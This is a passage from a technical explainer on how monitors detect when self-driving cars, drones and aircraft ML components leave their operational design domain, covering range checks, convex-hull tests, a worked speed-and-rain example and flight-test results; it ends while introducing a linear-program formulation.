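# Detecting when autonomous vehicles and robots operate outside their validated operating domain

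## The operating domain and what a monitor must decide

Self-driving cars, drones and robots work safely only under some conditions. Their developers therefore declare an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which the system should function, such as certain road types, weather, speeds and times of day. They then test the system and record its performance in service to gather evidence that it is safe in that domain. That evidence is much weaker once conditions change. For example, a good record on dry motorways is little evidence of safety on flooded ones. A monitor is a component that decides, while the system is running, whether current conditions are still inside the ODD. When they are not, the vehicle can hand over to a person or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place.

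### What an operational design domain contains

The term began with road vehicles. Many regulators and researchers repeat the definition in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard known as J3016 that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of that system, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography or time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle that may run only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

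Level 3 and Level 4 systems do all of the driving, but only inside their ODD. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help, so no one in the vehicle is responsible for noticing that the weather has worsened. Level 5 has no ODD limits in principle, but SAE International still expects the vehicle to stop and wait in conditions that a human driver couldn't handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

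The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has borrowed the idea of an operational design domain (ODD), applying nearly the same wording to a single AI component within a larger system, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its ODD limits approaches to a cone with an along-track distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and a sideways deviation of at most 4 degrees. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees either way, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

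Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the ODD suits cars because roads are relatively structured, whereas a robot in someone's home faces situations that vary in quite different ways. They want a more general and more formal version of the concept for robots in less orderly places.

A driving feature has a single ODD, however many variables go into it, and SAE International adds that the feature works as designed only when all of those variables satisfy the design criteria. A criterion can apply to one variable, such as a maximum speed, a maximum rainfall or a requirement for daylight. The definition does not rule out criteria that tie variables together, such as a maximum speed that falls as the rain gets heavier. A monitor that checks each variable separately can therefore differ from one that tests whole combinations,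 even if both start from the same ODD.

### The world, the ODD, the evidence and the training data

Four things are easy to mix up here:

- The **world** is every condition that the system could possibly meet.
- The **declared ODD** is the part of the world in which the developer intends the system to work.
- The **validated region** is the part of the space of conditions for which there is test or operating evidence of safe performance.
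- The **training distribution** is the source of the examples from which a learned component, such as a neural network that reads traffic signs, acquired its behaviour.

The declared ODD is a choice that can reflect revenue potential and risk management as well as technical considerations, according to SAE International. The validated region depends on evidence and can be smaller than the ODD, though ideally it would not be. Under the University of York's guidance in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and detects when those conditions no longer hold. If they cannot demonstrate enough, they may need to restrict the conditions further.

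Sometimes the shortfall is discovered only after deployment. In spring 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). One vehicle had entered a flooded, impassable road in San Antonio during severe weather. While it worked on a full remedy, Waymo tightened the weather constraints on its fleet, in effect narrowing the ODD in response to the evidence. The hazard described in the recall is a combination of standing water and a higher-speed road, which a list of separate weather limits and road types could easily fail to express.

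The training distribution is also different, because it concerns data rather than tests. A team can train a network on night images but never test the vehicle at night, or test the vehicle successfully in a kind of rain that appears in no training image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike a model's training examples, is therefore not the same as a condition outside the ODD.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw most of this as a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region is the world. Inside it lies the ODD, and inside the ODD lies the region that the learned model covers, which has holes in it. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car intended for the European market:

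- A Chinese traffic sign lies in the world but outside the ODD.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD but may lie outside the model's region, because the developers had too little data for the model to learn it.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because of how the developers set up the training, for instance by tuning it for the best overall score, is one of the holes.

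The three cases are very different for a monitor, although they might look alike to a passenger because the car misreads a sign in each. A monitor that checks only the ODD can catch at most the Chinese sign. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data may also catch the rare sign, but there is no obvious reason it would react to a hole, where the model is wrong even though the input looks familiar.

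The diagram has no separate outline for the validated region, and it idealises how neatly the regions nest. Dario and colleagues also draw the training distribution inside the ODD, though they concede that in theory neither has to contain the other. In their own data, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a set of synthetic runway pictures, lay inside the landing cone described above (about 64%). They removed the rest before training. Had they kept them, a monitor based on similarity to the training data could have accepted approaches outside the ODD.

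### The decision and its two errors

The monitor's task has a simple formal statement. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the vector of conditions that the system measures at some moment, such as speed and rainfall, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of all vectors that belong to the domain. The monitor must decide whether $x \in \mathcal{D}$. Since nobody can write down $\mathcal{D}$ exactly, the monitor uses an approximation $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. It accepts $x$ if $x \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}$ and flags it otherwise. This can go wrong in two ways:

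- A **missed exit** is a condition outside the domain that the monitor accepts: $x \notin \mathcal{D}$ but $x \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}$.
- A **false alarm** is a condition inside the domain that the monitor flags: $x \in \mathcal{D}$ but $x \notin \hat{\mathcal{D}}$.

(Some papers call a missed exit a "false positive", because for them a positive result means that the monitor accepted the condition. Elsewhere the same phrase means a false alarm.)

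A monitor can easily eliminate one kind of error, either missed exits by flagging every input or false alarms by accepting every input. Many monitors reduce $x$ to a single score $s(x)$ that grows with unfamiliarity, and they accept $x$ when $s(x) \le \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ enlarges $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, which can only add missed exits and remove false alarms. Lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a designer has to change the shape of $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, not just its size.

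False alarms are easier to measure than missed exits from the domain. Developers have plenty of conditions from inside the domain on which to count false alarms. To count missed exits, they need examples from outside it, which they have to choose or invent, and the measured rate depends heavily on that choice. A monitor that performs very well in tests with dense fog can still perform poorly in a mild combination of rain and speed that the tests left out.

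$\mathcal{D}$ must be approximated even when the developer has declared the ODD, partly because the declaration can be imprecise. Several of the ODD examples in J3016 use phrases like "fair weather conditions", which someone has to turn into numbers that a sensor can check. The larger difficulty is that evidence comes from a finite number of tests, while conditions vary continuously. Leahy and colleagues argue that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify an autonomous system. Gathering statistics on the road instead would mean running an unverified system for a long time. Any claim about conditions between the tested ones is therefore an inference, and the methods for building a monitor differ mostly in how they make it.

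$\mathcal{D}$ could stand for the declared ODD, the validated region, or the set of conditions in which the system would in fact behave safely. The last matters most, but no one can list it in advance. Dario and colleagues make the same point about a related set, the inputs that a given model handles correctly, since identifying them would require knowing both the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input.

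The definition of $\mathcal{D}$ changes how a monitor scores. Suppose an aircraft approaches with a roll of 11 degrees, one degree beyond the landing cone, and the software still finds the runway. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the declared ODD, the monitor is correct to flag the approach. Dario and colleagues, however, evaluate monitors by whether the model was right. They measure residual hazard, the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and availability cost, the proportion of safe situations that it wrongly rejects. By that standard, the same flag adds to the availability cost. Error rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition of the domain.

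A flag means that $x$ lies outside the approximation $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. The vehicle may have left its domain, or the approximation may be too small. Leahy and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, saying that methods must be able to distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose internal model represents that envelope badly.

How long a condition lasts also matters, because under J3016 a brief change is not necessarily an exit from the ODD. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they are obscured. The feature can continue for a while by other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and it prompts the person to take over only if the lines stay obscured for longer. A monitor that evaluates each instant separately may therefore judge $x$ correctly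 and still raise an unnecessary alarm.

### Six conditions to test a monitor on

An example with invented numbers shows where the methods differ. A team has validated a vehicle under four combinations of speed and rainfall, and it performed safely in each. During operation, the vehicle then encounters two new combinations.

| Condition | Speed (km/h) | Rain (mm/h) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | validated |
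| B | 110 | 0 | validated |
| C | 40 | 20 | validated |
| D | 0 | 20 | validated |
| Q1 | 100 | 18 | new |
| Q2 | 60 | 10 | new |

(Condition D is a single point and has nothing to do with the set $\mathcal{D}$.)

The team has tested high speed on a dry road, and heavy rain both at a standstill and at a moderate 40 km/h. It has not tested high speed in heavy rain, which is roughly Q1, or medium speed in medium rain, which is Q2. Both are novel combinations because the speed and the rainfall are each within the range the team has covered, but the two have not occurred together in validation. A driver would probably worry more about Q1, since a wet road lengthens braking distances and speed makes that worse. The four validated points do not contain this knowledge about tyres and water, so a monitor that has only those points must rely on some assumption about the space around and between them.

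Real systems have many more than two variables, and a vehicle can control only some of them. It largely controls its speed but not the rain, so a car at Q1 could move to a different point by slowing down.

Engineers have developed five main approaches to deciding whether a system is outside its domain. Range checks give each variable a lower and upper limit. Convex-hull monitors check whether the combination of values falls within the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the validated points. Distance and density measures score a new condition by how far it lies from validated ones, or by how many of them lie around it. Neural-network monitors, which include most OOD detectors, use the inputs and internal features of a learned component and need no list of named conditions. Predictors of unsafe behaviour estimate whether the system is about to fail, regardless of whether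 the conditions are new. Proponents of these approaches disagree on three questions. The main one is whether an untested combination such as Q1 should count as outside the domain when each of its values is allowed, and how much testing it would take to settle such cases. The second is whether any monitor can be relied on to notice conditions that nobody listed or measured. The third is how many false alarms are worth accepting for an earlier warning, given what the vehicle can do once warned.

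## Checking each condition against its own limits

The simplest monitor checks each condition against its own limits and raises an alert as soon as one value falls outside them. For example, a drone might have to stay between 20 and 50 metres above the ground and fly no faster than 10 metres per second.

This approach is easy to review because an engineer can check which requirement or test each limit came from, then try the monitor just below and just above that limit. Each measurement needs only two comparisons. A flag can also show which limit was crossed, so a pilot who reads that the altitude is too high knows to descend. A single score for how unusual the conditions are would not tell the pilot that. The measurements can come from separate sensors, such as a satellite receiver, so the monitor need not depend on the neural network it supervises.

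### Intervals, lists and map boundaries

A numerical condition such as speed gets an interval, a category such as road type gets a list of allowed values, and a position gets a boundary on a map, known as a geofence. The monitor joins all of these tests with a logical AND, so one failed test is enough for a flag. In the notation introduced earlier, the accepted set is

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}} = \{x : x_1 \in S_1 \wedge x_2 \in S_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_n \in S_n\}$$

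where $S_i$ is the interval, list or map area allowed for variable $i$, and $\wedge$ means "and". With two numerical variables this set is a rectangle, and with more it is a box with one dimension per variable. (Geofences are a small exception to the one-variable-at-a-time principle, because they test two coordinates together and can have any outline.)

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses the same structure in logic. Each attribute of the surroundings has a data type, and a statement compares one attribute with a fixed value. An ODD specification combines such statements. In Shakeri's example, a vehicle may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Monitoring then means checking whether the specification is true for the values the sensors report at the current time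 and place.

A specification rarely mentions every attribute, so Shakeri adds what he calls a permissive assumption, which allows all values of any attribute left out. A specification that doesn't mention road type, for example, permits every type of road. This keeps the logic simple, but leaving out a condition by mistake makes the domain larger.

*Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, gives a similar definition for aircraft components and extends it over time. A flight satisfies the ODD only if every state satisfies every constraint. In one example, a laser altimeter is valid below 15 metres and below 10 m/s. An aircraft passes through 10 metres at 5 m/s, 12 metres at 6 m/s and 14 metres at 8 m/s, all within both limits. It then reaches 15 metres at 9 m/s, and the whole flight fails because the altitude must be below 15 metres. This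 strictness leaves reviewers no room to disagree about what the monitor should have done.

### What the standards list and what EASA asks

Developers of road vehicles set limits on conditions listed in standards, mainly ISO 34503 (2023) and the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020). Both provide a taxonomy of attributes such as weather and road features. Shakeri objects to the usual name "ODD taxonomy" because the list describes conditions any vehicle could encounter. A particular vehicle has an ODD only once its developer has stated which values are acceptable for it.

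Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, adapted the general scheme of ISO 34503 to drones. Their model is a tree with three main branches:

- The environment branch covers weather, airborne particles, illumination, and connectivity, meaning communication and positioning.
- Static entities include the flight area, landing pads, geofences, trees and buildings.
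- Dynamic entities are the drone itself, with its altitude, speed and attitude, and any intruding drones.

This model grades rainfall from none to cloudburst and assigns numerical values to each grade. The values are needed because no sensor measures "light rain" directly. Torens and colleagues point to an earlier specification language whose DETERMINE statement can define light rain as droplets below a certain size and a rain rate below 2. Some attributes are still hard to detect. Cobblestone, for example, is easy to write into an ODD but may be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor.

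ASAM, a standards association, has developed OpenODD, a common format for such descriptions. In its concept paper, ASAM asked for a language that people and machines could both read and that would let software query individual attributes. The resulting framework has a structured format and a textual one. Torens, Schirmer and Durak expect it to become the unifying reference for the car industry.

Railways have begun to adopt this approach. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, that lists detecting the limits of the ODD among its purposes. The paper's example of an ODD is for a system that inspects welds in photographs. Experts set the same kind of limits that a car or drone would have: an acceptable brightness, a rotation between −30 and +30 degrees, and a shift of the workpiece of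 at most 5 millimetres.

In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes beyond separate ranges. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of a learned component inside it. Under this guidance, developers must define the ODD's parameters and, where applicable, trace them to those of the larger system. The system must also monitor whether its inputs stay within their boundaries, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A range check meets only part of this requirement, because distribution concerns how often values occur and, to some extent, how they occur together.

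EASA's definition of the ODD also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. Developers who set only separate limits for each parameter are therefore simplifying the ODD to a rectangle, which EASA allows but does not require.

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). (EASA calls this Level 3, but its levels differ from SAE International's.) Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

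### From a written domain to a running monitor

A limit in a document does nothing until software enforces it. Torens and colleagues automated most of that step with RTLola, a formal language for monitors that watch streams of data. Their worked example is a drone whose camera looks for people on a landing pad. The translation takes four steps:

1. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical model of the domain. Altitude, for instance, gets a lower limit of 20 metres and an upper limit of 50, with optional warning levels at 25 and 45.
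2. The modelling tool exports a text file that lists each attribute with its limits.
3. A script turns each attribute into an RTLola input and each limit into a trigger, which is a condition that counts as a violation.
4. An engineer matches the names in the ODD to the names in the drone's data, so that "Altitude_m" in the model refers to the field "alt" in the flight log.

The result for the upper altitude limit is short enough to read at a glance:

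```
input alt: Float64
trigger alt > 230.0 "alt upper bound exceeded"
```

The limit is 230 because the ODD gives height above the ground, whereas the flight log gives height above sea level. Both altitude limits in the published example are therefore 180 metres higher than in the ODD. The log also records altitude in millimetres, so the units have to be converted too. The fourth step is manual, and a mistake there would produce a monitor that works correctly but enforces the wrong limit. An audit of a range check therefore needs to cover the conversion as well as the original numbers.

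RTLola can run on recorded logs or, once compiled, on board the aircraft. Torens and colleagues tried it on logs from real drone flights, where it detected an altitude violation. They also simulated a Boeing 737-200 with an ODD of 10,000 to 15,000 feet and 300 to 430 miles per hour, and changed the autopilot's targets to force violations. These trials checked the translation from model to monitor. The logs could not show whether 50 metres was the right limit.

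The translator writes one trigger for each lower or upper bound. EASA's definition allows rules that tie two attributes together, but these would need an additional step.

### Margins for sensor error

Sensors are never exact, and a monitor that compares a noisy reading with the true limit will sometimes accept a value that is really outside. The usual remedy is to move the limit inwards. Suppose that the true value is $x$, the sensor reports $x + e$, and the error $e$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. To guarantee $x \le u$, the monitor should accept a reading only if

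$$x + e \le u - \varepsilon.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the reading exceeds $u - \varepsilon$, the true value can't exceed $u$ without triggering it, even when the sensor reads too low by the full $\varepsilon$. This margin also causes false alarms, because when the sensor reads too high by $\varepsilon$, the monitor flags any true value above $u - 2\varepsilon$.

If altitude readings could be wrong by up to 2 metres, for example, a monitor for the drone's range of 20 to 50 metres would accept only readings between 22 and 48, and it might flag a drone that was really at 47 metres. The drone from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) discussed below calculates its height by subtracting the terrain elevation on a map from the altitude given by satellite positioning, so its margin has to cover the combined error of both. If the error has no firm maximum, as with ordinary random noise,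 a margin can make missed exits from the range rarer but can't eliminate them.

Warning levels also give a drone time to react before it reaches a limit. The upper warning level of 45 metres is 5 metres below the limit, so a drone climbing at 1 metre per second would have 5 seconds to level off. To cover both sensor error and reaction time, a designer needs to add the two margins together. Shakeri leaves measurement error to future work, so his logic treats each reading as exact.

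### Flight tests of a person detector

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at DLR describe flight tests of a monitor of this kind. Their scenario was an air taxi that must not land while anyone is standing on the landing pad. A six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people, and a neural network looked for the mannequins in images from a downward-facing camera.

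The team gave the aircraft one set of limits and the network a narrower one:

| Condition | Whole aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | airfield | four overlapping geofences on the airfield |

Altitude, speed and camera tilt are limited because people cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera changes how a person appears. The geofences keep the drone above a fairly uniform background, because grass, trees, streets and cars would make the images harder to interpret. In this case the map boundary replaces a list of visual conditions that would be awkward to write out.

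The reasons for the limits are easy to follow, but some rest on little evidence. The team set the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. The speed limit reflects its drones' usual speed and the fact that the first images were clear, while the camera angle limits came from an initial estimate. Tracing a limit to its source makes it possible to question the limit, but the source may still be a guess.

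The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights the team deliberately broke the detector's limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and measured the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of labelled people that it found).

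| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network missed about half of the mannequins across all flights and 13% inside the limits. The table understates the difference between images inside and outside the limits, because its first row also includes the images from the second. Performance on the rejected images alone must have been worse than the first row's 0.74 and 0.51.

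This is good evidence that simple limits can remove many of the images on which a network performs badly, but weaker evidence that the limits are in the right place. The researchers sorted the images by the declared limits, so no image outside them could pass the monitor, and they did not report how many useful images it would have rejected. The tested violations were also large. A flight at 80 metres shows that the network performs badly far above its altitude limit, but not whether it would still have worked at 55 metres.

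The complete flights planned to stay within the limits all had a speed of 5 m/s, a vertical camera and an altitude between 20 and 40 metres. None was planned for 50 metres at 10 m/s with the camera tilted by 10 degrees, although the monitor would accept that combination. Small figures, motion blur and an unusual perspective would occur together there, so the high average inside the limits is weak evidence of performance under those conditions.

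On the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, stayed much the same as on other flights, but the amount of edges in the image was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A single limit between those numbers would have caught the fault, though only because someone had thought to measure edges. Torens and colleagues supplemented separate limits for such image properties with a distance measure, explained in a later section, that takes correlations into account.

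The monitor wasn't yet connected to the autopilot, so it couldn't abort a landing by itself. It marked the network's results as trustworthy or not and sent them to a person on the ground.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Airbus Helicopters has applied range checks to a component with far more inputs. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight during takeoff instead. It takes 25 readings of each of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at a rate of two per second, so each estimate depends on 350 numbers.

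The ODD gives each parameter a lower and an upper bound, which apply at all 25 time steps:

$$P_{t,i} \in [\underline{P_i}, \overline{P_i}] \quad \text{for every parameter } i \text{ and time step } t.$$

These bounds can be tighter than the sensor's range because there is too little data for some values or because the network behaves poorly on them. If the inputs are outside the ODD, the software marks the weight as invalid. The requirement also allows rules that combine parameters, such as one that invalidates the result when $P_1 < \alpha$ and $P_{10} > \beta$, even if each value is within its own range.

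The helicopter's range checks have an advantage in certification. They are written rules, so they can go through the ordinary process for aircraft software, in which engineers state a requirement and then test against it. The helicopter has a separate out-of-distribution detector, which learns what normal inputs look like without labelled examples. Valot and colleagues note that this type of learning is currently outside the scope of ED-324, the standard being drafted for AI in aviation.

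Because the ODD is a box, the developers could also use interval bound propagation, a method that feeds whole intervals through a neural network and calculates the largest and smallest values each layer can produce. They used it to verify that the calculations would stay within their specified numerical ranges for every input in the box, including combinations that nobody has tested. This rules out numerical overflow, but a calculation that stays within its ranges can still produce the wrong weight.

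On 2,110 test samples, the estimator's average error was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, within the permitted 3%. The paper doesn't report how well the validity check works, such as how often it rejects a good estimate or accepts a bad one. The 1.9% is also an average over the takeoffs in the data, which may not be spread evenly across the box formed by the limits.

A box with 350 dimensions accepts some physically impossible inputs. For example, if speed may lie between 0 and 90 m/s, a faulty sensor that jumped from 0 to 90 and back every half-second would satisfy the interval at every time step, although no helicopter can change speed that fast. Either a rule about changes between readings or the separate out-of-distribution detector would have to detect the fault.

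### Why Q1 and Q2 pass

In the invented example of speed and rain, the four validated conditions cover speeds from 0 to 110 km/h and rainfall from 0 to 20 mm/h. A range check built from them accepts every combination of speed and rainfall within those ranges. Q1 (100 km/h in 18 mm/h of rain) and Q2 (60 km/h in 10 mm/h) both pass. The check would also accept the most dangerous combination, 110 km/h in 20 mm/h, although the team has tested those two values only separately.

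Wider margins are a poor solution because they would also reject conditions in which the vehicle has already performed safely. To reject Q1 with separate limits, the team would have to lower the speed limit below 100 km/h even on dry roads, which would also reject B, or lower the rain limit below 18 mm/h even for a stationary car, which would also reject C and D.

### Rules that join conditions

Proponents of range checks can reply that the permitted region need not be a rectangle, because they can add conditional rules, such as a lower speed limit in rain. EASA's definition provides for such rules, and the helicopter software uses them. A conditional rule keeps most of the advantages of a simple limit, since a reviewer can still read it, question it and test both sides of it.

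A conditional rule can also contain knowledge that isn't in the test data. Suppose that a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance $R$ that its sensors can see. If we ignore reaction time, its highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2 \mu g R},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With an invented view of 80 metres and a friction of 0.7 on a dry road, the limit is about 119 km/h. If rain halves the friction, it drops to about 84 km/h. The team could therefore require at most 84 km/h whenever it rains, and it could trace that number to a physical requirement.

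Another team might prefer to allow only speeds that it has actually tested in rain, which would mean at most 40 km/h. All four validated conditions satisfy either rule, but the rules treat the new combinations differently:

| Check | Q1: 100 km/h, 18 mm/h | Q2: 60 km/h, 10 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits only | accepts | accepts |
| Also at most 84 km/h in rain | flags | accepts |
| Also at most 40 km/h in rain | flags | flags |

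The teams disagree over Q2 because they define the domain differently. The first wants to include every condition its physical model predicts is safe, while the second stays closer to the conditions it has tested. The second team is still making an inference, because its rule accepts 40 km/h in 10 mm/h of rain, a combination it has not tested either.

Rules like these need few additions to Shakeri's grammar. He lists conditional statements as a future extension, but the grammar already contains "not" and "and", which are enough to write a simple one, such as "not (rain is above 0 and speed is above 84 km/h)". A speed limit that falls smoothly as the rain gets heavier would need an extension, because each statement compares an attribute with a fixed value. An engineer could approximate it with several rules, each setting a lower fixed limit for heavier rain.

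No language can supply the idea that two conditions interact. The formula above accounts for friction, but heavy rain can also shorten the distance a camera sees. If the view drops from 80 metres to 50, the highest safe speed falls from 84 km/h to about 67. A team that considered only the rain's effect on tyres would write a sensible, well-documented rule, but its monitor would accept a car doing 75 km/h in that rain, which is above the safe speed.

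Sometimes an incident reveals an interaction that engineers had missed, as the flooded road in San Antonio did for Waymo. Engineers can look for such interactions in advance, and physics helps them decide where to look, but the helicopter's 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and even more combinations of three. A forgotten rule is also hard to spot in an audit, because every limit on the list may be correct and traceable while the monitor accepts the dangerous combination just as it accepts a tested one. A convex hull built from the four validated points alone would reject Q1, even if nobody had thought of the interaction.

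## Testing the whole combination against a convex hull

With two variables, the convex hull of the validated conditions is the shape formed by a rubber band stretched around pins marking those conditions. A convex-hull monitor accepts a new condition if it lies inside the hull or on its edge, and flags it otherwise. This is a joint test because it checks all the values together.

### Averages of tested conditions

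Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be the validated conditions, each a list of values for $n$ variables. The hull consists of all their weighted averages:

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}} = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1 \right\}.$$

Q2 (60 km/h in 10 mm/h) belongs to the hull of the four validated points because it is an average of three of them:

$$Q2 = \tfrac{3}{22}A + \tfrac{4}{11}B + \tfrac{1}{2}C.$$

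The speed comes to $\tfrac{4}{11} \times 110 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 40 = 60$ and the rainfall to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 = 10$. Other weights work, such as $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on B, $\tfrac{1}{8}$ on C and $\tfrac{3}{8}$ on D, but the monitor needs only one set.

No weights produce Q1 (100 km/h in 18 mm/h). To see why, calculate 2 × speed + 7 × rain for each validated condition. The results are 0 for A, 220 for B, 220 for C and 140 for D. An average of these numbers can't exceed the largest of them, so every condition in the hull satisfies

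$$2 \cdot \text{speed} + 7 \cdot \text{rain} \le 220.$$

Q2 gives 190 and passes. Q1 gives 326, so the monitor flags it.

This inequality is the only limit the hull adds to the range checks. It removes a triangle of area 700 from a rectangle of area 2,200, which excludes about 32% of what the range checks accept. It acts as a speed limit that is 110 km/h on a dry road and falls by 3.5 km/h for each additional mm/h of rain. In Q1's rain, the limit is 47 km/h.

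With a convex hull, the monitor is also guaranteed to catch every exit from the true domain if that domain is convex and contains every validated condition, because the whole hull then lies inside it. A domain is convex if it contains every condition on the straight line between any two of its conditions. The designer doesn't have to choose a threshold or assume that conditions follow a bell curve or any other distribution. Changing the units from km/h to miles per hour doesn't change any decision.

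Convexity is a strong assumption, though. The friction rule in the previous section allowed at most 84 km/h on any wet road, but the hull accepts 100 km/h in 1 mm/h of rain, since 200 + 7 is only 207. If the friction rule is right, this is a missed exit. The hull's speed limit declines steadily between B and C, whereas a tyre can lose much of its grip as soon as the road is wet.

The answer also depends on how the designer expresses each variable. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a designer could reasonably record speed squared instead of speed. With the same four tests, the hull's limit in 10 mm/h of rain would then rise from 75 km/h to about 83 km/h.

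### Hidden extrapolation and the applicability domain

Statisticians met the same problem in regression, which fits an equation to data and uses it to predict new cases. Predicting beyond the data is called extrapolation. The extrapolation is hidden when each input is within its own range but the combination is far from anything in the data. For example, a house-price model might be fitted to homes of 30 to 300 square metres with 1 to 10 rooms. A 10-room home of 40 square metres passes both range checks, and the equation returns a price without warning, even though the data contain no similar home.

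A statistician can spot such a case on a graph when there are two inputs, but nobody can when there are six, so the check needs a procedure. *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model* (Brooks, Carroll and Verdini, 1988) compared several common estimates of a model's domain with the convex hull of its inputs, and gave a simple way to classify a new case as interpolation (inside the hull) or extrapolation (outside it).

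Chemists have made a similar check part of their rules. They use models that predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from numbers called descriptors that represent its structure. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for validating these models, one of which requires a defined "domain of applicability". European chemicals law lets companies use predictions where experimental data are lacking, if they can justify the model's validity. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a new chemical resembles the ones used to build the model.

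Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, tried several definitions on two models that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Each model used five descriptors and had learned from 378 compounds. The definitions included three shapes that are also candidates for a vehicle monitor:

- A bounding box gives each descriptor its lowest and highest value in the training data, like a range check. It ignores correlations between descriptors.
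- A rotated box lines its sides up with the directions in which the data vary most, which accounts for correlations. It can still contain large empty areas.
- A convex hull fits the outside of the data more closely than either box, but it can also contain empty areas.

The hull always lies inside the bounding box, so it rejects at least as many compounds. In this comparison, it was among the methods that rejected the most.

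Rejecting more compounds is useful only if the model would have predicted them badly. Sahigara and colleagues therefore compared prediction errors on rejected and accepted compounds. If the rejected compounds have smaller errors, the boundary is probably in the wrong place. A vehicle team can apply this check to any monitor if it has performance data from both sides of the boundary.

### Finding the weights instead of drawing the shape

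*Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that a hull can be stored as a list of its corners or as a list of inequalities, one for each flat side (facet). Checking a new condition against the inequalities takes only some multiplication and addition, so they seem the natural choice for a small onboard computer.

For the speed and rain example it is, because the hull has four sides. But in the worst case, the number of facets grows roughly like $N^{n/2}$, where $N$ is the number of points and $n$ is the number of variables. A hull of 1,000 points in 10 variables can have about 8 trillion facets, far too many to calculate or store.

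The monitor can avoid the facets by searching directly for the weights. This is a linear program, a problem in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. For a new condition $x$, the program is:

$$\text{find } w_1, \dots, w_N \ge 0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i w_i v_i = x.$$

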